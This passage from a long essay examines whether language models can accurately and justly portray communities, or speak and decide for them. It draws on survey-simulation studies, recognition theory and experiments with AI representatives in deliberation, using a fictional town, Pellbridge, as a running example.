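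Ma and colleagues offer two conjectures about the causes that they can't test with their study design. The first is that tuning for helpfulness may make models answer yes too readily. The second is that people write that opera is for the rich and hip-hop for the young, but hardly anyone lists everything they listen to. This extends the point about unlabelled authors, because even members of a group may describe it by its stereotypes, and their habits may never reach the web.

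Models can also understate differences between groups. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) simulated an experiment on support for affordable housing. The responses of Google's Gemma models depended strongly on how close the housing would be, but they didn't reproduce the differences associated with owning a home, which a city council would want to know about. Correcting for exaggeration by shrinking every gap between groups would make such cases worse.

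### Learning from a community's own conversations

Most of these studies give a model only a description of people in a prompt. A developer could reply that this method causes the distortion, and that a model trained on what a community's members write to one another would do better.

Lin and Wei (2026) provide some support in *CommunityBench*, a set of 12,149 test items from 6,919 communities on Reddit, a site where people post in topical forums and vote on each other's comments. In one task, a model reads a post and several replies, usually about four, and picks the reply that the community liked best. The 17 models they tested were right between 30% and 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. All the models they compared did better with a summary of a community than with only basic information about its forum, and best with its raw conversations.

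Lin and Wei then trained a small model on the communities' preferences and had it answer survey questions as particular individuals. This was consistently more accurate than prompting with demographic details, which suggests that practice at predicting group preferences carries over to surveys. But the training data came from thousands of online forums, and the people in the surveys weren't known members of any of them, so the experiment didn't test whether a model trained on one community's text portrays that community well.

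Training on a forum solves much of the problem of unlabelled authors, because the developer knows where the text came from, but it leaves open which members the text represents. Lin and Wei built their descriptions of communities from the 50 posts with the most votes, which favours what the majority already likes, and outsiders can usually vote too. Reddit publishes only the difference between upvotes and downvotes, so they had to estimate how divided each community was. Accuracy was lower for small communities, which a general model is likely to know least about.

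Their results also show why one score isn't enough. DeepSeek-R1 predicted distributions of preferences closer to the real ones than any other model did, but it ranked the community's favourite reply first only 10% of the time, well below chance. A model can get a low average distance by giving every reply a similar share, which avoids flattening a community but provides very little information about what it prefers.

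A model trained on a community's own text can still lose the community's range of views when developers tune it afterwards. If the library trained a model that perfectly matched letters from every family on the cannery estate, and the letters were split 60–40 over the street signs, the model's answers would be split 60–40 too. Tuning it on the preferences of raters who were split the same way could then shift its answers to 98–2.

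## Whether an accurate portrayal is enough

If tuning turns a community's 60–40 split over street signs into 98–2, the obvious repair is to restore the 60–40 split. This assumes what might be called the accuracy view, which holds that a model wrongs a group when it portrays the group falsely and that the remedy is a more accurate portrayal.

Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, think developers should ask whether a portrayal of a group is just. They accept accuracy as useful evidence but reject it as the goal. They find that much research on whose values and perspectives AI systems should reflect does treat accuracy as the goal. Researchers collect survey answers or ratings from a group, adjust a model to reproduce them more closely, and measure the improvement. This approach is attractive because false portrayals hurt people, and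 because researchers can compute how far a model's answers are from the group's.

### Stereotypes, insults and gaps

Researchers distinguish allocative harms, where a system affects who gets a job or a loan, from representational harms, where it affects how people see a group and what standing the group has. The main representational harms are stereotyping, demeaning and erasure.

Stereotyping may show up only across many outputs. One picture of a smiling woman does no harm, but Engelmann and Susser cite research on image search in which women appeared as "smiling" or "beautiful" and men as "leaders" or "engineers". A single output can demean people, as when image-labelling software labels a photograph of a person of a particular race with the name of an animal. Erasure means leaving a group out, for instance by having no image labels for non-binary people, or representing the group with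 a dominant group's symbols. A model would erase the wedding customs of Pellbridge's cannery estate if it showed the residents marrying according to the customs of the rest of the town.

The accuracy view handles the wedding pictures well, because they are wrong. It has more trouble with insults. Suppose a chatbot mentions a real burglary whenever anyone asks about the cannery estate, but never mentions crime when asked about the harbour district. Every sentence is true, but a defender of the accuracy view could reply that the selection misleads people into thinking the estate has more crime. If the estate does have more crime, that reply fails, and a resident applying for a job could still reasonably object to the chatbot mentioning the burglary every time.

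### The argument against accuracy

Engelmann and Susser's first premise is that an accurate portrayal can help keep a group's status low. Their example comes from Safiya Noble, a scholar of information and technology, who reported in 2013 that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. They think these results were more or less accurate for the United States at the time, but arguably reinforced associations that give women a lower social and economic status. They see a case for showing more variety than the statistics support, though they grant there are reasonable arguments against it.

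"Mostly" could hide an inaccuracy here. If 65% of doctors were men and 90% of the pictures showed men, the results would correctly show that most doctors were men but greatly exaggerate the proportion. The accuracy view could explain what was wrong with that. Supporting the premise requires a case in which exactly proportional results do harm. Such harm is plausible, since a girl who sees 65 men in 100 pictures still learns that doctors are usually men, but Engelmann and Susser don't measure this effect. The American life insurers who used census figures to justify paying Black customers less are a stronger example, because their policy could do harm even if the figures were accurate.

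Their next premise is that nobody has clear authority to define an accurate portrayal of a group. The researchers who tested descriptions of peoples on China's border faced this problem when they had to choose between community members and trained ethnologists as scorers. A company can invite members of a group to decide, but it usually controls who takes part, what they may discuss and whether their answers change the model.

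The last premise is that groups are divided and changing, so a portrayal has nothing fixed to match. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib, whom Engelmann and Susser cite, describes a culture as a conversation among many voices and generations. The usual tuning methods combine raters' choices into one score, which removes their disagreements, so recruiting a more diverse panel of raters doesn't solve the problem. Members of the group may then feel pressure to conform to a portrayal that its more powerful members prefer.

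A defender of accuracy can answer that an accurate portrayal of a divided group shows the division. Engelmann and Susser point out that someone must still decide whether to average the views, weight them or keep them apart, and that each choice favours some account of the group. They are right, but some accounts are still better than others. A model that describes the cannery estate as unanimous about street signs is wrong however one groups the residents' opinions.

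The problems of authority and division can make accuracy hard to define or establish, but that doesn't show it is the wrong standard. A standard of justice would face the same problems, since people within a group also disagree about what justice requires. Only the argument from Noble's example implies that a portrayal could wrong a group even if everyone agreed that it was true.

### Portrayals that change people

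Groups also change because of how others describe them, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect. People who learn how others classify them may adopt the label, resist it or change what it means, and the experts then have to revise their description. One of Hacking's examples is multiple personality, which American psychiatrists began to diagnose more often around 1970. At first, patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists came to expect this of new patients.

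A portrayal can therefore become accurate by changing the people it portrays. Suppose 40% of letters from the cannery estate are written in a plain, formal style, and a popular writing assistant produces that style 90% of the time. If the residents' share moves a fifth of the way towards the assistant's each year, it will be 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ after t years, or about 85% after ten years. The assistant's error will have fallen from 50 percentage points to about 5, although nobody has improved the assistant.

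Some experimental evidence suggests that AI tools can pull people's writing in this way. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people from India and the United States complete writing tasks related to their cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western styles, changing both what they wrote about and how they wrote. They also increased the Americans' writing efficiency more than the Indians'. That gap is a separate problem, because people whom a tool serves less well may find it harder to take part in work or politics as equals.

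The experiment measured what people wrote during the tasks. It doesn't show that the Indian participants would keep writing this way without the assistant, or that they came to see themselves differently. The result also isn't quite Hacking's effect, because the assistant changed their writing without telling them what Indian writing was like. But the text could still create a loop if people publish what they write with such an assistant and developers later collect it as Indian writing, train new models on it and use it to check whether those models portray Indians accurately.

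Someone who thinks this would be a loss can't cite inaccuracy as the reason, because by then the models would match what people write.

### Parity of participation

Engelmann and Susser take their alternative standard from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser's *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics* (1996). Fraser holds that a society is just only if its arrangements let all adults deal with one another "as peers". She calls this parity of participation and sets two main conditions for it. People must have enough resources to be independent and have a voice, and the cultural norms built into laws, institutions and everyday practices must express equal respect for everyone and give everyone a fair chance to earn esteem.

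For Fraser, recognition means having equal social standing, and misrecognition means that institutionalised norms deny people that standing. Her example is a Black Wall Street banker who can't get a taxi to pick him up. He has money and legal rights, but the drivers don't treat him as a peer. By contrast, a skilled white factory worker who loses his job after a speculative merger lacks resources, but not because anyone looks down on him.

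Parity means being peers, not being equal in number. Fraser (2007) observes in *Feminist Politics in the Age of Recognition* that some communist countries had nearly as many women as men in their legislatures, yet women were still far from being men's peers. By the same reasoning, a page of search results with 50 male and 50 female doctors doesn't establish parity, though it might contribute to it.

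Some people may also lose standing without injustice. Fraser thinks a society may devalue racist identities because unjustly devaluing others is part of those identities. It may also consider its low opinion of creationism when deciding who allocates scientific research funds, but not when deciding who gets health care.

A group that demands recognition must show that the majority's institutionalised norms deny its members parity. It must also show that the practice it wants recognised doesn't deny parity to any of its own members or to outsiders.

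Fraser applies these tests to the French ban on headscarves in state schools. She thinks Muslims easily pass the test between groups because no similar ban applies to Christian crosses, but the law France passed in 2004 forbids large crosses and permits only small ones. The test within the group is whether allowing headscarves would worsen women's subordination. Some French republicans said it would. Fraser sides with multiculturalists who replied that French Muslims disagree about what the headscarf means. If the state treated the headscarf as simply patriarchal, it would in effect let male supremacists interpret Islam for everyone.

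The two tests can give a different result from a test of accuracy. Suppose Pellbridge's employers consult a chatbot that describes people on the cannery estate as unskilled. Some older residents ask the council to have it describe the estate as a place where men fish and women keep house. The residents have a good complaint between groups, because they could lose jobs over the present description, but their request fails within the group, because the new description would lower the standing of the estate's women. The request would fail even if most women on the estate did keep house, although the new description might then pass a test of accuracy.

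### Affirming a distinct identity

Charles Taylor argues in *The Politics of Recognition* that people work out who they are in dialogue with others, sometimes by struggling against what others want to see in them. A demeaning picture can therefore do lasting damage if the people it depicts come to believe it. Equal rights are only part of the remedy, because they give everyone the same things, while people also want others to acknowledge what is distinctive about them. Treating a minority as if it were like the majority denies its members that acknowledgement, even if they have every legal right.

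Suppose every model used in Pellbridge writes about the town as if it had one script and one history, but this doesn't disadvantage families on the cannery estate. On Taylor's account they could still complain that the models assimilate them to the majority, but on Fraser's they would have to show that omitting their script and history keeps them from taking part in the town's life as peers.

Fraser thinks the remedy depends on the obstacle, and sometimes the remedy is to recognise a difference. If a mostly Christian country holds an election on a Jewish holiday, it puts Jewish voters at a disadvantage and should move the date. But some people need others to stop attributing so much difference to them. GPT-4 tended to open with "Hey girl!" when it answered as a Black woman, and affirming a distinctive identity would probably make that problem worse.

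She also objects to grounding recognition in self-realisation. People disagree about what a good life is, so a claim that depends on one idea of it binds only those who share that idea. A claim that depends on psychological damage fails if the psychology is wrong, even though the banker has a complaint against the taxi drivers whether or not they hurt his self-esteem. Such a claim can also easily lead to blaming victims for their state of mind.

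Taylor sets a limit on his own demand. He thinks we should start by presuming that a culture that has given meaning to many people over a long time has something of value to offer, but that nobody can demand a favourable verdict before anyone has studied the culture. Such a verdict would be condescending, and judges still using their own standards would be praising others "for being like us". A chatbot tuned to call every tradition rich and vibrant gives verdicts of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* describes a similar worry, that esteem without accurate knowledge is not real esteem and may be a further insult.

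Accuracy matters more for Taylor than for Fraser, because recognition for Taylor means affirming what is distinctive about a people, and nobody can do that while getting it wrong. Fraser's banker needs the taxi drivers to know only that he wants a ride.

### Beliefs or behaviour

Researchers who study representational harm have a related dispute about where the harm lies. Jennifer Chien and David Danks argued in 2024 that definitions of it focused too much on behaviour and should also cover harm to what people think and feel. Suppose a teenager on the cannery estate reads a chatbot's contemptuous description of her neighbours, believes it and tells nobody. If no one's behaviour changes, there is no harm under a purely behavioural definition, though for Taylor this is a central case of misrecognition.

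Fraser identifies misrecognition by looking for public obstacles, such as laws and customary practices, because other people can verify them. She denies that it is simply a matter of others thinking badly of someone. She also worries that if prejudice in people's minds were the injustice, ending it would seem to require policing their beliefs.

That worry applies less to chatbots, because a developer can change what a model writes without supervising anyone's thoughts. It is less clear whether a chatbot's answer is the kind of public obstacle Fraser has in mind. One rude answer to one teenager probably isn't, but a model that gives the same portrait of a group to millions of people, including teachers and employers, is much more like an institution. Engelmann and Susser can therefore use her account without claiming that every insulting sentence is an injustice.

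The teenager's case still counts against measuring behaviour alone. She might decide years later not to apply for a job, and nobody would connect that decision to the chatbot. A researcher who asked her about her neighbours before and after she read the description could detect the harm much earlier.

### Judging without a formula

Armstrong and Thompson, in *Parity of Participation and the Politics of Status*, argue that it may be impossible to work out what parity requires in a particular case. A woman may be a peer of men at school but not at work, and a measure that raises people's standing in one respect can lower it in another. Same-sex marriage gives gay couples the same standing as straight couples, but some queer critics object that it also strengthens the advantages of married people over everyone else. Armstrong and Thompson complain that Fraser simply declares that extending marriage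 and ending its privileges are both compatible with parity. Because cultures change and mix, it can also be hard to identify the groups whose standing is in question.

Engelmann and Susser reply, following Fraser, that parity was always meant to be applied through public argument rather than like a formula. People have to debate whether a portrayal lowers a group's standing and whether an alternative would do better. But Armstrong and Thompson had already considered this reply, and they point out that citizens can choose among the options compatible with parity only if someone can identify them, which is often the hard part.

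The appeal to debate is also circular, as Fraser admits, because a fair debate about parity requires the participants to be peers already. She thinks the circularity is harmless, since taking part in a practice differs from taking part in evaluating it, but she leaves the explanation for another occasion. The circularity is a practical problem for the cannery estate, because if the rest of the town doesn't take its residents seriously, people at a public meeting about how the chatbot portrays them may not either.

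Another objection is that parity may justify falsehoods. If only one surgeon in ten is a woman, a developer hoping to raise women's standing could have a model report that half are. That would mislead a student choosing a career and hide the inequality from people who want to end it. Engelmann and Susser don't endorse such a policy. They leave open when an idealised portrayal becomes a "counter-productive distortion", and accept that reliability and trust also matter. They again answer that people should decide collectively.

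It helps to separate illustrations from reports. Someone who asks for a picture of a surgeon hasn't asked how many surgeons are women, so a picture of a woman asserts nothing false. Someone who asks for the percentage should get the true figure. A page of image search results is a harder case, because some users treat it as a set of pictures to choose from and others as a sample of the profession. A search engine could show a varied set and state the actual percentage beside it.

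The objection that accuracy is necessary for detecting misrecognition is the hardest to answer. Engelmann and Susser concede much of it by calling inaccuracy a useful sign of possible misrecognition. But accuracy is needed more than they acknowledge. Nobody could notice that a model had replaced the estate's wedding customs without knowing what those customs were. Fraser also requires claimants to show that institutionalised norms deny them parity, which is partly a factual claim about how others treat them. If a silicon sample of taxi drivers wrongly indicated that drivers pick up everyone, the banker's experience would look like bad luck.

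Pellbridge's council could therefore have good reason to show people from the cannery estate as engineers on its recruitment posters, even if few of them are. It would still need to know how many of them had applied for engineering jobs and how many the local firms had turned away.

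## Whether a model may speak or decide for a community

Even an accurate and respectful portrait of the cannery estate wouldn't entitle anyone to write letters in its name. The council's letter about the ferry raised the same problem for all of Pellbridge. Philosophers worried about speaking for others well before anyone could use a language model to do it.

### Speaking for others

Linda Alcoff's *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) discusses Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote about the lives of Indigenous women in the first person. At a feminist book fair in Montreal, Indigenous writers asked her to "move over". They objected that readers curious about Indigenous women would buy her books instead of theirs, but they didn't question her intentions.

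Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects how an audience understands their words and how seriously it takes them. When privileged people speak for less privileged ones, they often reinforce the difference between them, even if they say nothing false. Alcoff still rejects speaking only for oneself as a general rule, because some people would then have no advocate. She asks speakers to question their urge to speak, consider how their position shapes what they say, take responsibility for what they say, and look at its likely effects.

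The ferry letter does badly on these tests. A councillor decided to send it and chose what to ask for, but the model's local turns of phrase make it sound as if it came from the residents. Cameron's readers could find out who she was, but an official who reads "we depend on the crossing" in Pellbridge's idiom has no sign that a councillor chose the demand.

### When an audience makes a spokesperson

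Wendy Salkin's *Speaking for Others* (2024) describes how listeners can make someone a group's informal representative, which Salkin calls audience conferral. Such representatives range from Martin Luther King to a neighbour at a school board meeting. After Booker T. Washington's 1895 speech in Atlanta, for example, many white politicians and donors treated him as the spokesman for Black Americans, who had never chosen him.

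Salkin thinks that people who speak for a group can be valuable, especially to groups that formal politics neglects, but can also do serious harm. They therefore have duties, such as consulting the people they speak for and taking their criticism seriously. Even someone who never wanted the role can have duties, because the audience will act on what they say.

A model could end up in a similar position. Suppose an official at the ministry likes the ferry letter, gets access to the model, and asks it whether Pellbridge would accept three sailings a day. If the official plans the timetable around the reply, the ministry is treating the output as the town's answer. This can happen without the residents' agreement or knowledge.

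The duties are harder to transfer to a model. A person in this position can tell the ministry "I don't speak for them", or go home and ask the residents. A model gives a disclaimer only if somebody has arranged for one, and it has no standing to lose if it misrepresents the town. The people who set it up and use it must therefore answer to the residents. The council is the most responsible, because it set up the model and could withdraw it. The ministry is also partly responsible, because it gave the model this role by relying on it when it could have written to the residents. Each office may refer complaints to the other, so the residents need to know in advance which one will retract a false statement.

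### An agent that reaches the same outcome

Engineers have mostly tried something more modest, an AI agent that represents one person who knows about it. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a standard for such agents. An agent needn't use the same words as the person. It represents them well if the group's decision turns out, on average, as good for everyone involved as it would have been with the person there. In simplified form, the agent's error is

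max over τ and Q of |E[Q(ω) | person, τ] − E[Q(ω) | agent, τ]|,

where τ is a procedure for reaching a decision, ω is the decision it produces, and Q is a way of valuing decisions. An error of zero means that replacing the person makes no difference to the expected value of the decision under any of the procedures considered.

This standard sensibly ignores differences in phrasing, but it makes people with little influence easy to represent. If a committee always ignores Ruth, an agent that argues the opposite of her views will leave the committee's decisions unchanged and so have no error. Taking the largest error across many decision procedures would help, because Ruth's comments might matter under one of them, but the experiment by Jarrett and colleagues used only one procedure.

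Jarrett and colleagues used records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed divisive political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers trained two models, one about thirty times the size of the other, to write only the criticisms. One participant, for example, had accepted a tax on wealth but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The larger model made the same point, while the smaller one agreed with the draft.

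When the trained models replaced one person or the whole group, the predicted approval of the final statement fell little or not at all. In a different test, another language model compared the final statements with the originals. Even the weakest model came within 13 percentage points of the best possible score when it replaced one person's criticism, and within 30 when it replaced everyone's. No human judged any of the results. Jarrett and colleagues suspect that the drafting model tends to disregard unusual criticisms, which is Ruth's problem. They present the agents as a way to test decision procedures in simulation, and don't advocate using them in place of people who can be held to account.

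### Agents that take part while their users are away

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents stand in for real users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It periodically checks the open discussions, joins those it has enough notes for, and writes an opinion in the user's name. It also ranks proposed consensus statements and can add its own. A published voting rule, the Schulze method, then picks a winner by comparing the statements in pairs. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written.

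By the time of the report, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Opinions were more alike when agents wrote them from their notes (average similarity 0.745) than when they first interviewed the user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar (0.747).

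Only 33 opinions came from interviews about the topic, and similar opinions may sometimes reflect real agreement. But 36 people are unlikely to have chosen the same opening words, so the agents probably filled gaps in their notes with what a language model tends to write on the subject.

Letting users correct their agents is supposed to catch such errors. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site, only eight had ever revised an opinion, although the site sends weekly emails about actions that may have misrepresented them. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. Holding an agent to account also takes more work the more it does, because a correction changes only what it writes in future. A user whose agent has made the same mistake in twenty discussions has to find and fix each one.

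### Budgets by proxy

Whether people like being represented in this way is a separate question. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had each of 746 people in the United States try three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities in AI policy, in random order and on different topics. On privacy, for instance, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

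| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant debated with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| AI representative | An agent interviewed the participant, then debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without a debate | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, as measured by one questionnaire. Representatives closed slightly more than half of the gap on the ten-point ratings above, and about 40% on ratings that participants gave during the process. Participants considered direct discussion and representation about equally fair, and both fairer than the single AI.

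Participants generally thought their agent had represented their opinions accurately, yet most still preferred to take part themselves. Their ratings of the agent's accuracy explained almost none of that preference, so more accurate agents might do little to change it. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Others liked not having to argue, or found it hard to keep up with the AI agents when debating in person.

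Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which AI personas took the place of the people represented. Agents moved the budget closer to their personas' wishes when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. Speaking later also helped, as did running on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the four other models. In the study with people, participants with less cooperative agents were also keener on representation relative to direct discussion. Each user therefore has a reason to want a stubborn agent, but a user who knows this, or can pay for a better model, gains influence and leaves everyone else with less. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

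AI personas always played the other members of the group, so the study involved no discussion between humans. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people, participants split evenly on whether they would prefer that or an agent. Each agent also represented only one person. A resident of the cannery estate who briefs an agent to speak for her can't authorise it to speak for her neighbours.

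### The empty chair

Sometimes the people affected by a decision haven't briefed anyone to speak for them. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a tool for such cases at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how to make their university more sustainable. All of the students had chosen to attend, and most already cared about the subject.

The tool transcribed the conversation in each of four small groups, and GPT-4o generated three fictional people who had a stake in the matter but weren't there, such as a local shop owner or a university maintenance worker. Each had a biography, an income and political leanings. The students chose one, read what that person might object to or find missing, and discussed whether to take it into account. They could also generate a question from that person for a panel of experts.

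The students said the tool had raised points they hadn't considered. One said of Tony, an invented business owner, that "he can't afford to care about" climate change the way the students did. Some groups then wrote questions about the cost of green policies for small businesses. But most of the generated questions didn't make the final list, and several students found them too general. The students reported more empathy afterwards for people who disagreed with them, but they had also spent the day talking to one another, and there was no comparison group.

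One student warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", which is close to the complaint against Cameron. The maintenance staff worked at the same university, so the organisers could have invited one of them. Fulay and Roy didn't ask any staff or business owners whether the invented characters resembled them, and they acknowledge that people who have no control over such a portrayal may feel misrepresented. The student suggested listing missing points without attributing them to a character. Nobody would mistake such a list for a shop owner's testimony, and it would keep most of the benefit, since the cost to small businesses is worth discussing even if no character raises it.

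### Five statements for a hundred people

A language model can also write a short list of opinions instead of acting for anyone. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) adds a mathematical guarantee that the list represents people proportionally.

Suppose 100 people answer a survey and the list will have five statements, so that each statement represents 20 people. Balanced justified representation guarantees that no group of 20 or more people would all rate the same possible statement at 5 or higher despite each being assigned a statement they rate below 5. The same holds for any other rating in place of 5.

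The procedure finds the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, gives it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and repeats with the remaining 80. To see why this works, suppose it neglected a group in the way described, and consider the first round in which it gave any member of that group a statement. The whole group was still waiting when that round began, so there was a possible statement that at least 20 of the people waiting rated 5 or higher. The procedure must have chosen one at least as good, so all 20 people who got it rated it 5 or higher. One of them belonged to the supposedly neglected group, so the procedure can't have neglected that group.

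The language model writes the statements and predicts how each person would rate them, and the proof assumes that it does both perfectly. In a sequel, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove a weaker guarantee for models that make mistakes, which approaches the original guarantee as the mistakes get smaller. They also divide the length of the list among views in proportion to how many people hold them. If nine people hold one view and a tenth holds the opposite, the majority's view gets nine-tenths of the words, because two statements of equal length would be misleading.

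The guarantee covers only groups that are large enough and agree closely enough. If 15% of a town's residents lived on the cannery estate, a list of five statements could leave them out entirely, and the town would need at least seven statements for the guarantee to apply. Even then, it ensures only that at least one member of the group gets a good enough statement.

In a trial about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, Fish and colleagues showed five such statements to a new sample of 100 people in the United States and matched 20 people to each. Of the 100, 93 said that their statement captured their opinion perfectly (75) or mostly (18). This was an easy topic because many people wanted much the same things, such as privacy and a way to opt out. In a later trial on abortion, 84 of 100 people still chose one of the top two ratings on a seven-point scale. For a list that GPT-4o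 wrote in a single step, without the elaborate procedure, the figure was 78.

### Agreeing with a statement

The 93 people hadn't written the opinions that the model summarised. They read five finished statements, and the researchers matched people to statements to maximise the ratings. It is impressive that nearly everyone could find their own view on a short list, but nobody in the trial let a model act for them.

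People can read a whole statement before agreeing with it, but if they let a model represent them, they accept statements it hasn't made yet. Suppose a resident of Pellbridge says that a statement in favour of the ferry captures her view perfectly, and the ministry then offers the town a free bus. She can still say whether she agrees with the statement, which hasn't changed, but a model that represents her has to respond to the offer. Her approval of last month's statement doesn't give it permission to do so.

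A list of statements can also represent people without deciding anything. The list on abortion had three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against and one in between. People on both sides could feel well represented because it included opposing views separately and didn't make anyone accept a common position. A model that has to send the ministry a single reply can't do that. Fish and colleagues suggest that, when much is at stake, participants should vote on the list alongside their own statements before anyone adopts it.

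### Letting the output decide

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, judge such projects by six democratic values: equality, participation, authorisation, conciliation, transformation and collective intelligence. For them, authorisation includes holding those in power to account. Conciliation means that the losers have reason to accept the result, and transformation means that people change their views by dealing with one another.

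Lazar and Manuali think accurate summaries by language models could help governments take in thousands of responses to a public consultation, though models tend to miss rare but important points. They also think AI representatives are worth testing, since these might follow people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do. But they want language models kept away from formal decisions. Anyone can recount a majority vote, but a model may produce a different consensus statement on the next run, and someone who loses by it can't inspect how the model weighed their opinion.

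This objection is strongest against a model that writes the decision itself. Habermolt counts rankings by a published rule, so a losing user could check the count, but couldn't easily check why each agent ranked the statements as it did. Human voters don't have to explain their ballots either, but a ballot is the voter's own whatever the reasons behind it. An agent's ranking has authority only if it reflects what its user wants, so somebody has to check that it does, and few of Habermolt's users did.

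Revel and Pénigaud (2025) give a different reason for caution in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it, so a model can offer at best a reasonable interpretation, which people should use as a guide and not treat as settled. The committee of Ines, Tom and Ruth, for example, accepted or rejected the same proposal depending on the voting procedure. A model's synthesis of the town's opinions could be a good way to open a meeting about the ferry, but the council would be hiding its own choice of procedure if it treated the synthesis as the meeting's result.

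### What people learn by taking part

So far, the agents have mainly found out what people want and passed it on. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* objects that this leaves out half the purpose of politics, which is also supposed to form citizens. In ancient Athens, most male citizens spent a year on the council that set the assembly's agenda. A few professionals could have done the work faster, but serving taught citizens how to govern. Alexis de Tocqueville, who travelled through America in the 1830s, thought juries were slower than judges and made more legal mistakes, but taught people to take responsibility for decisions.

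On this view, a perfect agent could do the most damage, because its user would have no reason to step in. A resident whose agent handles every consultation never has to explain to a neighbour why she wants signs in one script, or hear why he wants two. Lazar and Manuali agree that nobody can develop civic virtue by delegating politics to a machine. They add that agents built from an initial survey treat people's preferences as fixed, and that even regular updates wouldn't replace meeting people who disagree.

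In a study by Anthis and colleagues, participants' own budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a direct discussion and 13.9 points after an agent debated for them. The difference is small, but the figures are weak evidence about civic learning. Some of the movement may have come from answering the same question twice, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion or debate in between.

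The objection is also weaker when a tool doesn't replace anyone's participation. Most people who receive a consultation about ferry timetables don't answer it, so an agent that replies for them doesn't deprive them of practice in self-government. Neither does a program that explains a planning document in a resident's first language. Cosmos Institute accepts this use because it makes taking part easier, and Lazar and Manuali also favour such help with public discussion outside formal decisions.

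### People who would otherwise go unheard

By Cosmos Institute's own figures, only about 30,000 of Athens's 250,000 to 300,000 residents, all men, had political rights. The system did nothing to form women, slaves or foreigners as citizens. Modern public meetings also exclude people, though less openly. If Pellbridge holds its meetings at seven in the evening, the cannery's night-shift workers can't attend and miss what they would have learned there.

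Low and colleagues argue that delegating to agents could extend participation to people who lack the time or access to take part directly, if the agents worked better than theirs did. That seems a real gain for a night-shift worker who briefs an agent, reads what it wrote and can withdraw it, even if a meeting at a different hour would be better.

The case for letting a model speak is much weaker for workers who never briefed one. At a single meeting, a rough guess at their objections may be better than silence. Over time, though, a council that can simulate night-shift workers has less reason to change the meeting time so they can attend. Low and colleagues warn that agents could create "the appearance of broad participation" while distorting the outcome. Simulations are also often least reliable for groups that have produced little text, and these groups are the most likely to be absent.

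The council could still use the model before the meeting to work out what the night shift might object to. It could then meet the workers at the cannery gate when their shift ends at six in the morning and ask which of those objections they would have raised.

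## Models that communities define and govern

Meeting the night shift at the gate would still leave the council in control of the model. Families on the cannery estate might prefer a model of their own, which they could train on letters they chose to share and could switch off whenever they liked. The idea behind such projects is that a model represents a community when the community controls it. Control seems a more promising basis than likeness for speaking in a group's name, because it could provide the authorisation and accountability that a good likeness lacks.

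But control alone can't be enough. If the estate's residents' association trained its own spam filter, it would have complete control over a model that represented nobody. The view makes more sense for models that somebody already presents as portraying a group or speaking for it. Even then, "control" covers four powers that different people can hold: contributing data, defining what counts as a good portrayal, deciding how others may use the model, and withdrawing from it. Pellbridge's residents could only contribute, because the library committee judged the letters, the council chose where to display them, and nobody offered a way to take a sheet back.

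### Fifteen choirs and a songbook

The singers in The Call had more say than that. The Call was an exhibition at one of Serpentine's London galleries from October 2024 to February 2025, according to Serpentine's *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst*. Herndon and Dryhurst, artists based in Berlin, composed a songbook of hymns and vocal exercises and travelled around the UK to record fifteen choirs singing from it. Researchers at IRCAM, a French music institute, trained models on the recordings with help from the company Stability AI. Visitors could sing into a microphone and hear a model harmonise with them, as Kafka reported in *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst’s “The Call”* (2024).

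Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Data Card* lists 483 recordings. For each choir, engineers placed eight microphones close to individual soloists, four around the room, and one that picked up sound from every direction.

Herndon told Art Basel that AI models are "collective accomplishments", and that a data trust would let the choirs govern the terms on which others used the recordings. In a data trust, people pool their rights over data, which trustees manage for them. Serpentine instead built a "Trusted Data Intermediary", a team of its own curators, legal experts and an independent data steward. The title of Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) puts "Trust" in inverted commas. Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training* mentions shared decision-making and legal constraints as particular challenges.

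### What the singers wanted

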